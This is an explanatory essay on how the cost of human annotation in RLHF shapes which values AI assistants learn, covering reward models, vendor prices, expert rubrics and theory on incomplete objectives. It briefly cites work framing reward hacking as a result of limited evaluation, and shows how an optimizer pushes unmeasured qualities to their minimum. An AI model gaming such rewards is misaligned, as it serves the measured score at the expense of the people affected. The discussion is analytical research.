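# How the cost of annotation shapes which human values get encoded in AI models

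## How paid judgements become a model's behaviour

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. At this stage, a model can continue an essay or a forum thread, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which requires examples of good answers and judgements of answer quality. Much of this material comes from annotators (also called labellers, raters or crowdworkers), who write, compare or grade answers, usually for pay. Many work through data vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell their work to AI developers.

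Annotation is expensive. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF (the training method described below). Developers therefore save money by asking a simpler question, hiring fewer people, covering fewer subjects, or using data that someone else collected. Any of these savings can change what the developer learns about people's preferences, and so which values the finished model acts on. The size of the change depends on how the developer processes the annotators' judgements and uses them to train the model.

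### From one judgement to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF, the score comes from human judgements.

Cost shaped the method from the beginning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to use human judgements to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Such training can run to thousands of hours, and paying a person to score all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive". Instead, they asked contractors to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and trained a second program, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. The reward model then did the scoring. Each comparison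 took a contractor three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of contractors' time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to language with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. This step, known as supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 more prompts, annotators ranked several candidate answers, most of them from the fine-tuned model, and the developers trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, which involved no annotators, the model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores.

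Suppose one of the prompts is "I'm struggling with a loss", an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Answer A reminds the user that healing takes time, and answer B hopes that the user's faith will bring strength. An annotator picks A. The only record of this is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a note that A won. A collection of such pairs is a preference dataset.

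To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives the answers scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA-rB))

Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference counts; adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best fit is the gap at which the formula gives 0.6. Solving for the gap:

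rA - rB = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60/40 split gives about 0.41, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2. Very different groups of people can produce the same gap of 0.41. Everyone might mildly prefer A and often click carelessly, or 60 people might firmly want A while 40 just as firmly want B.

The calculation also assumes that the training data preserves the split in votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on vote proportions with ones trained only on the majority verdict. Under majority voting, a 60/40 split gets the same label as a 100/0 split. No finite gap between the two scores fits 100/0 perfectly, so training keeps pushing them apart until some other constraint stops it.

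The model is then trained to earn high scores, not to reproduce the annotators' split. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty, with a weight of 0.02, when the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. If training reached the exact optimum of that trade-off, a score gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/0.02), which is hundreds of millions. Real training stops well short of this, but it can still turn a modest majority among annotators into something close to a fixed habit in the model.

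The 1952 Bradley-Terry formula is still in use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reports on both Bradley-Terry reward models and a newer type that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

### Forms of feedback, and what a budget decides

Answers can be judged in several ways. In a pairwise choice, the annotator picks the better of two answers. In a ranking, the annotator puts several in order, which yields more pairs per sitting. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time "to speed up comparison collection"; ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. In a rating, the annotator grades a single answer, say from 1 to 5. In a written explanation, annotators say in their own words what is wrong with an answer or why they prefer it. Explanations carry the most information and take the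 most work to collect and use. With a rubric, a person or a program grades an answer against a written list of criteria.

Other forms don't need a paid annotator for each judgement. A thumbs up or down is a single click, typically from an ordinary user of the product. An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. These checks need a right answer, which a condolence message, for example, doesn't have. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

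A budget affects four decisions: the form of feedback, the choice of annotators, which tasks to pay for, and whether to reuse old data. On the choice of annotators, Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". When choosing tasks, a developer can't spend the same month of expert time on both programming problems and questions about grief. On reuse, Lambert reports that many newcomers to RLHF skip human data altogether and work with AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Anyone who does so inherits whatever the earlier project decided about feedback, annotators and tasks.

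### What it means to encode a value

A model encodes a value if, across many prompts and phrasings, it reliably favours answers that express that value. For example, a chatbot that consoles nearly all bereaved users in secular terms, however they word the request, has a secular leaning, even if nobody at the company intended one. A single condolence that mentions God is only weak evidence of a religious leaning.

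Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured a similar idea in *Value Drifts*. They asked a model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and they took the average probabilities as the model's value on that topic.

The results from Bhatia and colleagues limit how much preference pairs can explain. In their experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, supervised fine-tuning quickly set most of the values. On one dataset, a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Later training on two popular preference datasets had much less effect, though under one algorithm the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27. They attribute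 this to the pairs, whose chosen and rejected answers express almost the same values and differ mainly in length, tone or style. When they built pairs that took opposite stances, one common algorithm changed the model's values considerably, but PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, still barely changed them.

Preference pairs are therefore one of several ways that values enter a model, and often a weaker one. Annotation costs also affect fine-tuning. Annotators wrote the example answers used to fine-tune InstructGPT. *Value Drifts* used two cheaper datasets, one of users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and one of machine-generated examples. A developer who uses such data instead of paying annotators to write answers probably passes on some of the source model's leanings to the new model.

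### Four ways to lose a value

Many people in the grieving user's position may want an answer that takes their faith seriously. This preference can be lost at four points.

The simplest way for a value to be left out is that nobody asks annotators about it. A project that buys judgements only on code and spreadsheets never shows an annotator a message from someone in mourning. Even if such a message appears, annotators may be told to judge only which answer is clearer. Among the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, only about 1% asked for a moral judgement. Cost may not be the reason, since most of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers and reflect what they used the model for.

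Sometimes the dataset includes a relevant prompt, but none of the candidate answers expresses the value. If both answers are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the better secular one, and the data will record that choice as if the annotator were satisfied with it. Lambert points out that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown. Zhang and colleagues found that candidate answers often leave values out. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on everyday prompts, only 15% of the sets on average contained any answer that leaned towards traditional values, a category that includes religious ones. When they instead asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure was 60%.

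Aggregation, the turning of several people's judgements into one training signal, can remove a value that annotators did express. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer a secular condolence and four prefer a religious one. A majority vote records only a win for the secular answer. If all ten judgements are used instead, the reward model may learn to score the secular answer 0.41 higher, and the last stage of training still favours the answer with the higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's faith in this example. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users vote down information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns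 to leave the information out, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed it.

Finally, developers may record a preference and then discard it. An annotator might mark the religious answer as much better and add a note about why. If training uses only which answer won, the strength of the preference and the note are lost. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on which annotators could show how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers left out the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. At OpenAI, annotators marked whether each answer "expresses moral judgment", but the formula for training the reward model does not use that label. The OpenAI interface also encouraged annotators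 to record ties between answers of similar quality, which the developers then dropped from training. Five years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had kept ties in training and treated each as a 50/50 split.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a preference was outvoted, was discarded or never existed. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between annotator pools, had to leave out two well-known datasets for this reason. In PRISM, a single participant judged each conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2 was released with combined scores and no record of who gave each rating.

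### When is cost the cause?

The annotation budget may explain only part of this. The evidence for its role comes in three levels of strength, which support different claims.

Ouyang and colleagues write that a single contractor labelled most comparisons "for cost reasons". Their paper does not show how this affected the model, because they did not train a second one on comparisons that were each labelled by several annotators. They only remark that more labels could help to show where annotators disagree.

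Some cheaper or simpler choices come with no explanation, and guessing at the motives behind them is risky. Anthropic did not explain why it ignored preference strength, and ignoring it saved nothing on annotation because the annotators had already given the strength ratings. A choice that looks like thrift may also have another reason. Ouyang and colleagues say OpenAI kept its team to about 40 contractors because a small group of people working full-time is easier to communicate with.

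Unlike the other two, an experiment changes one choice and measures the effect on the model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on making deployed chatbots more engaging, comes close to testing OpenAI's practice of saving money by using one annotator per comparison. Three annotators judged each pair independently, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the contradictory ones, and one random label per pair. The data with less agreement still trained the reward models effectively, which counts against the idea that using a single annotator must do damage. But the researchers tested how well the reward models predicted which answers people find engaging. A reward model can do well on that test by learning what most people like, and still fail to reflect the preference of the four in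 ten annotators who wanted the other condolence.

Unlike developers' stated reasons, experiments can show the effect of a choice, but they don't show why a developer made it. Zhang and colleagues found that models learned a wider range of values when the candidate answers differed more. They achieved this with a one-sentence change to the prompt that generates the answers, which requires no extra annotators. Developers who don't make this change are therefore probably not skipping it to save on annotation.

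## What judgements cost and which tasks labs pay for

Lambert counts the collection of human preferences among the most opaque parts of RLHF. The few public prices come from different stages of the process, and a price from one stage is a poor guide to the others. A developer pays a data vendor for a contract, the vendor pays annotators by the hour or by the task, and some of the judgements are unusable.

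### A contract with a data vendor

The $500,000 contract in Lambert's example lasts six weeks. The developer and the vendor first agree on instructions, long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers a batch of judgements every week. The developer uses the first batches to narrow its goals and adjust the method, and should expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones for poor quality. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. If it doesn't, the developer still has to keep collecting judgements, sometimes on answers from a model it no longer trusts.

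Discarding data raises the real price of the judgements that remain. If a developer discarded a third of the judgements it bought, each remaining one would cost 50% more than its invoiced price. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

Buying preference data early and storing it is a poor solution, because preference pairs work best when the candidate answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so they lose value as the model changes. Postponing is also difficult, because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Customers have to book weeks in advance for mathematics and code, where demand is highest.

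According to Lambert, vendors also give priority to customers with large budgets or influential brands, and they often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A small group that wanted judgements from hospice chaplains, for instance, would probably wait longer because it would have neither a large budget nor a famous name.

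The default terms of these contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so a project that can't afford its own contract can't simply use another buyer's data. These terms may be one reason why, as Lambert reports, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### The price of a single judgement

Lambert does not give a price per judgement, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates one from 2023 list prices. The Google researchers wanted to know whether an AI judge could replace human annotators in tasks such as choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.

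For the human price, they took Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries came to 304 words on average:

304/50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

For the AI price, they took GPT-4, which cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. Each comparison used 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. It ran twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because an AI judge may favour an answer for its position:

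2 × (0.830 × $0.03 + 0.061 × $0.06) ≈ $0.06

Neither figure is money spent on the experiment, which took its human labels from existing datasets and its AI labels from Google's own PaLM 2 model, not GPT-4. Lee and colleagues note that they left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up an AI judge.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives Tencent's own price for comparing one pair of answers, which was ¥6.3 with three annotators, or ¥2.1 per judgement. Each prompt had nine answers, which makes 36 pairs, and the paper puts the total at about ¥150 per prompt, against ¥0.32 for an AI judge. The human figures don't quite agree, since 36 pairs at ¥6.3 would cost ¥227. With either total, the AI judge was several hundred times cheaper, a far wider gap than Lee and colleagues estimated.

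More recent prices for AI labels are easy to find because AI companies publish their per-token prices. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what a fixed budget buys from people and from AI. Its AI-generated preference pairs cost $0.010 each for helpfulness and $0.019 for summarisation, at July 2026 rates for fairly small open models. Nearly all of this paid for judging, because the AI judge voted 32 times on every pair. One vote on a helpfulness pair cost about $0.0003.

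Their price for human annotation, $1.30 per example, is much older. They derive it from a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on annotators for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. In that project, people tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, which is different work from choosing between two summaries. Researchers still had to rely on this figure in November 2026, which shows how little anyone has published since about the price of human preferences.

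Other studies from 2026 did pay annotators, but for simpler tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. Each label cost $0.083, which implies about 25 seconds of work, while a label from GPT-5.2 cost $0.001. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three annotators per item cost £0.41 in total, or about $0.18 per judgement. An AI label cost at most $0.0025 on a self-hosted model but about $0.36 from GPT-5.2 Pro, twice the price of one human judgement. AI judges therefore save money mainly when the developer accepts a less expensive model.

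The price per label can also be misleading when some labels are bad. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", online annotators cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students cost $68.75. The researchers had to pay all the online annotators but kept the answers of only some, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples and made them more expensive than the students. Measured per correct answer, the online annotators were cheaper again, at $59.82 against $85.13. Which group is cheaper can therefore depend on what the buyer counts as a good label. On a question of values there may be no correct answer to count, and a buyer who filters out unusual responses could be paying extra to remove a minority view.

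### One budget, several ways to spend it

The table below shows the very different things that half a million dollars buys at these prices. For the expert option, suppose that one expert takes three hours to write a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, that a second expert takes an hour to review them, and that both earn $90 an hour. That was the median rate advertised for mathematics and science roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' daily analysis of data vendors' job listings. On these assumptions, each rubric costs $360.

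| Option | Price per item | What $500,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per item | $0.67 (2023) | about 746,000 items |
| Ten annotators per item | $6.70 (2023) | about 75,000 items |
| One AI label per item | $0.06 (2023) | about 8.3 million items |
| AI-generated pair with 32 AI votes | $0.0102 (2026) | about 49 million pairs |
| Expert-written and reviewed rubric | $360 (2026, assumed) | about 1,400 rubrics |

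The prices come from different years and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The expert figure also overstates what the buyer gets, because it leaves out the vendor's share. At $180 an hour, the same budget would pay for about 700 rubrics.

No option is best for every purpose. With ten annotators per item, a developer could see that four of ten people wanted the religious condolence, but could cover only a tenth as many prompts as with one annotator per item. With AI labels, the developer could cover nearly any subject, if the AI judge's preferences are an acceptable substitute for people's. With rubrics, the same money buys detailed standards for 1,400 situations, and the results depend heavily on which situations the developer picks.

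### What vendors advertise in late 2026

The going rate for an annotator's time varies enormously. Across all kinds of work, the median advertised rate on 5 December was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which draws on 3,262 rates from 49 vendors. Professional fields pay more, but the choice of vendor matters at least as much as the field:

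| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the difference in pay arises because vendors recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying vendor advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in a typical category of work. Specialisation within a field probably explains part of the rest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, compared with $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

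Language does not predict pay well either. For English, the vendors' median pay ranges from $12 an hour at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. On the site, the vendor Mercor offers a *Bilingual German Generalist Expert* $48 to $52 to write and classify German prompts on sensitive topics. That is close to the overall median, even though the job requires a second language. Mercor offers a *Geophysics Expert* $80 to $90.

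Advertised rates are a poor guide to what annotators earn. Of the 350 roles in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), 54 have no stated rate. Some jobs also offer very little work. *Italian Annotator (Remote)*, which gives no rate either, is for at most 30 hours in total. Many annotators in Europe and the US are not paid for training, meetings and breaks, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Someone who does ten paid hours at $50 after five unpaid hours of preparation earns about $33 an hour. The medians also describe advertisements rather than hours worked, so a posting for one specialist lawyer can affect them as much as a posting that recruits hundreds of people. AITraining.jobs earns commissions when people sign up through some of its links, so it has an interest in the work looking attractive.

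The rates also don't show what AI labs spend. The closest figure comes from a vendor, Mercor, which pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That is eight of Lambert's $500,000 contracts a day, or about $930 per contractor per week. The figure covers Mercor's payments for all its customers, and leaves out its own charges and everything that labs buy elsewhere. No lab appears to have published a comparable figure for its own spending on human data, so outsiders can't tell how that spending is divided between, for example, code and conversations about grief.

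### How an expert's criteria become a reward

The high rates go mostly to people who do work other than picking the better of two answers. Katya, a former journalist and Mercor contractor, describes such a project in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They then wrote an ideal answer to each question and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and the project ended within days of her joining.

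The feature attributes this shift to the limits of training on people's ratings, which had made chatbots good at sounding clever but left them too unreliable for much practical use. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test existed for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies paid professionals to write tests for such work. On this account, labs wanted more useful models and were not trying to save money. Annotators had also become less necessary for writing example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that stronger models now produce better ones than most human writers can at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

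Turning the list of criteria into a training signal takes a few steps. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep a deposit, and a lawyer writes three criteria. The answer should state the legal deadline for returning the money (5 points), explain which deductions are lawful (3 points), and suggest asking for an itemised list (2 points). An AI judge reads the model's answer and checks each criterion. The reward is the share of points that the answer earns:

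reward = points earned / points available

An answer that gives the deadline and suggests the itemised list, but omits the lawful deductions, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.55, and the algorithm equally reinforces the two answers that scored 0.7.

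Suppose one of those two answers is patient and the other scolds the tenant for not having read the lease. The rubric gives them the same reward. An AI judge that notices the difference may be instructed to ignore it. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model trained to write research reports. The judge scores one criterion at a time, from 0 to 2, and is told to "Judge only the specified aspect(s), not any other qualities of the answer." This instruction keeps scores consistent, but it also means that a quality no criterion mentions has no direct effect on the reward. Tone can still shift during training toward whatever tone correct answers happen to have.

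A rubric is expensive to write but very cheap to reuse, because it can be used to grade every answer the model gives to that prompt, whereas an annotator who compares two answers has judged only those two. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on most of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, and used a Gemini model as the judge. Judging cost about $12 for the whole run. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before it began to fall, and answers to the prompts held back for testing became a third shorter.

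*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) presents a method designed around limited expert time. Experts grade a sample of outputs once, the developers condense those grades into weighted criteria, and an AI judge applies the criteria from then on. Before training starts, the developers check that the rubric ranks answers as the experts did. They acknowledge that the rubric may fit cases outside the sample less well, and propose that experts grade again from time to time. Each new round of grading takes more expert hours, so a developer who is short of money has a reason to do it less often.

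Other developers have a model write the rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models from OpenAI wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. The researchers say they chose this partly because few human-written rubrics existed in these fields and partly to avoid "costly human annotation". A human expert then influences the reward only through the reference answer, so the model writing the rubric can easily leave out a consideration that the expert took for granted and didn't write down. The researchers did not measure whether this changed the values of the resulting models.

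### Why code and mathematics need fewer judgements

In code and mathematics, the automatic checks behind verifiable rewards can replace even the AI judge. Lambert notes that these checks can also produce preference pairs, with a correct answer marked as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. They also work for some simple instructions. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, software can check the first letters but not the poem's quality.

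The savings from automated grading grow with the amount of training. If a run needs a million graded answers, paying annotators $0.67 per answer would cost $670,000. A reward model avoids most of that cost, but the developer has to buy new comparisons as the model being trained changes. With a set of tests, the developer pays a programmer once to write it, and after that pays only for some computing time.

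People still have plenty to do in these fields. AITraining.jobs listed 350 open coding roles, with a median rate of $60 an hour. According to Lambert, much of the remaining human work in post-training is prompt writing and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Where a check is available, experts can spend their time making new problems instead of judging answers.

Developers have a financial reason to favour subjects with checkable answers, because an hour spent on a programming problem produces a test that can be reused, while an hour spent comparing condolence messages produces a limited number of opinions about those particular messages. It is much harder to show that this reason has decided any lab's budget. Customers pay for coding assistants, so a lab might buy the same programming problems even if every kind of feedback cost the same.

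### Which values professional tasks carry

A rubric for legal or financial work contains values. It rewards accuracy, completeness and attention to what the client asked for. It can also include professional norms, such as caution about uncertain claims or respect for confidentiality. Some of those norms are moral, and a civil rights attorney may well bring a different sense of fairness to a rubric than a corporate lawyer.

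Other values seldom come up. A criterion has to be specific enough for different judges to apply it in the same way, so "states the deadline" works better than "treats the tenant with respect". *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written criteria for law and finance, presents "objectivity" and "style-neutrality" as essential strengths of the approach. They probably are for a tax question, but style may be most of what matters in a reply to someone in mourning, and two thoughtful experts could disagree about whether to mention God.

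Work for non-specialists can have the same emphasis. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan quotes a recruitment email he received in November. Mercor was looking for "generalists" to write prompts and reference answers and to grade models on general reasoning, including whether an answer is correct.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of which occupations get attention by matching 29 public tests of AI agents to American jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations include a task with at least five test prompts. Coverage is high in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and law (5 of 7), and low among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89) and in education (9 of 62). It is also high in community service (10 of 14), so the divide is not simply between technical and caring work. But Mercor sells this kind of data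 and gains from pointing out gaps. The count also leaves out the private data that labs train on, and a job can count as covered even if the tests' criteria ignore how the model treats people.

Labs do pay for some work directly about values. According to AITraining.jobs, the median rate for red-teaming and safety work, in which people look for harmful behaviour in a model, is $90 an hour for roles open to US residents, the same as for mathematics and science. But this work mostly concerns what a model should refuse or avoid, and much less which of several harmless answers suits a particular person.

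Cost has more influence over which prompts get a rubric than over what each rubric covers. At $360 per rubric, a developer has to leave most situations out. But an expert who is already writing a rubric can add a criterion about tone in a few minutes, so if a legal rubric ignores tone, the price of one more criterion is unlikely to be the reason. *Rubrics as Rewards* even has a category called "Pitfall", which could hold a line such as "blames the tenant". Rubrics can also cover softer qualities. In a chapter summary published by Manning, Lambert lists creative writing and model personality among the uses of rubric-based rewards.

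### HealthBench: paying for good communication

The clearest counterexample to a narrow focus on correctness is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models' answers about health. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics' 48,562 criteria. An AI judge applies them to a model's answers, much as in the tenant example.

Many of the criteria concern medical accuracy and completeness, but others cover how a model should talk to people, including whether it asks for missing information before giving advice, admits uncertainty, recognises an emergency, and adapts its language to a patient or a clinician. A medically correct answer can lose points because a frightened layperson couldn't follow it. At the $360 per rubric assumed earlier, 5,000 rubrics would cost $1.8 million. OpenAI's real costs may have been quite different, but the project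 clearly took a great deal of expert time, and OpenAI devoted part of that time to communication.

HealthBench therefore shows that a lab can turn values like these into criteria when it pays for them. But as a test, it affects a model's behaviour only if developers train or select models with it in mind. Physicians rather than patients also set its standards of good communication. A patient who wants a blunt prognosis, or who wants the family to hear the news first, might have written different criteria.

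## What theory predicts when some values go unmeasured

Even HealthBench's thousands of criteria leave out things that some patients care about. Economists and computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, training a model to improve on the values someone measures makes it worse on the others. Researchers still have to check whether real chatbots meet those assumptions.

### What happens to the attributes left out

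*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that acts on the person's behalf. The person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person can include only some of them in the machine's objective, and the machine keeps increasing those for as long as it can.

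Suppose three goods share 30 units of a resource, and the total benefit is the sum of the square roots of their shares. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. An even split is best:

√10 + √10 + √10 ≈ 9.49

If the objective includes only the first two goods, the machine gets its best score by giving each of them 15 units:

√15 + √15 + √0 ≈ 7.75

The third good ends up with nothing, because moving any unit left there to a measured good would raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the machine's improvements settle at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

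The damage may come late. If the shares start at 5, 5 and 20, the total benefit is 8.94. As units move from the third good to the other two, the benefit rises to 9.49 at the even split, then falls towards 7.75. A developer who stopped checking halfway would have seen only improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender with four attributes, whichever two they put in the objective.

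In the three-goods example, the loss is limited because no share can fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where things can get much worse. It gives two conditions under which a fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the total benefit below any level one cares to name:

- For any level of benefit, changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or leaves the person below that level. (In mathematical terms, the possible states that reach the level form a compact set.) This tends to hold when extra amounts of an attribute matter less and less.
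- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.

When both hold, a better optimization method doesn't help, because the fault lies in the objective.

### Older results about paying people

Economists had already studied this problem in people's pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task. Without their adjustment for the risk to the teacher's income, the formula amounts to

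best reward = B1 - B2 × d

Here B1 is the value of one more unit of effort on tested skills, B2 is the value of one more unit on creative thinking, and d is the effort on creative thinking that each extra unit on tested skills displaces. If B1 is 10, B2 is 8 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 6, not 10. But the two kinds of teaching may also support each other. If each extra unit on tested skills adds half a unit on creative thinking, d is -0.5 and the best reward rises to 14. A strong reward for what is easy to measure is a problem only when it displaces effort on something else.

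Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus even for work that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor. If courtesy and attention to detail are essential but nobody can measure them, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This assumes that the contractor will do some decent work without a bonus.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a driverless car. Its designer can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. They also compare an AI system's reward to a contract. Contracts have gaps partly because it is expensive to think through every situation, draft a clause for it and collect evidence of a breach. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, which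 makes the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

### Where the annotation budget comes in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that the objective can't include everything, without modeling cost. Cost appears only in their recommender example, where advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose revenue and engagement quality for the objective.

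*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adds an explicit budget to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Evaluating each quality costs at least a certain amount, including data collection. If that amount were $50,000, a budget of $500,000 would cover at most ten qualities. When a model can use tools such as a browser or a calendar, the developer also has to check how the tools work together. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 20 tools create at least 210. Doubling the budget along with the number of tools would therefore cover a much smaller share of the qualities.

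Applying these papers to the values of chatbots requires two inferences. The first, that annotators' pay counts as a cost of measurement, is hard to dispute. The second is that developers leave out the qualities that are most expensive to judge, rather than simply those that matter least to them or their customers. No theorem supports the second inference, and the evidence on lab spending is too limited to settle it.

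The theory suggests how to spend a limited budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine which wastes no resources will at first increase the total benefit if its objective covers the attributes that currently add the most benefit per unit of resource. With shares of 5, 5 and 20, those are the first two goods. Once the shares are even, the developer has to stop optimising or change the objective. In RLHF, the developer would probably need new judgements on qualities outside the current reward to notice that this point had arrived, so one who pays for data only once could easily miss it.

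### How a choice between two answers hides strength of feeling

A developer can also ask about a value and still measure it badly. Suppose 60 people mildly prefer answer A, which gives each of them a gain of 1, and 40 people strongly prefer answer B, which gives each a gain of 3. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though its total benefit is 60 × 1 = 60 and B's is 40 × 3 = 120. Hiring more annotators from the same population doesn't help, because A would still win about 60% of the comparisons.

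Adding up gains in this way assumes that one person's gain is comparable with another's. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

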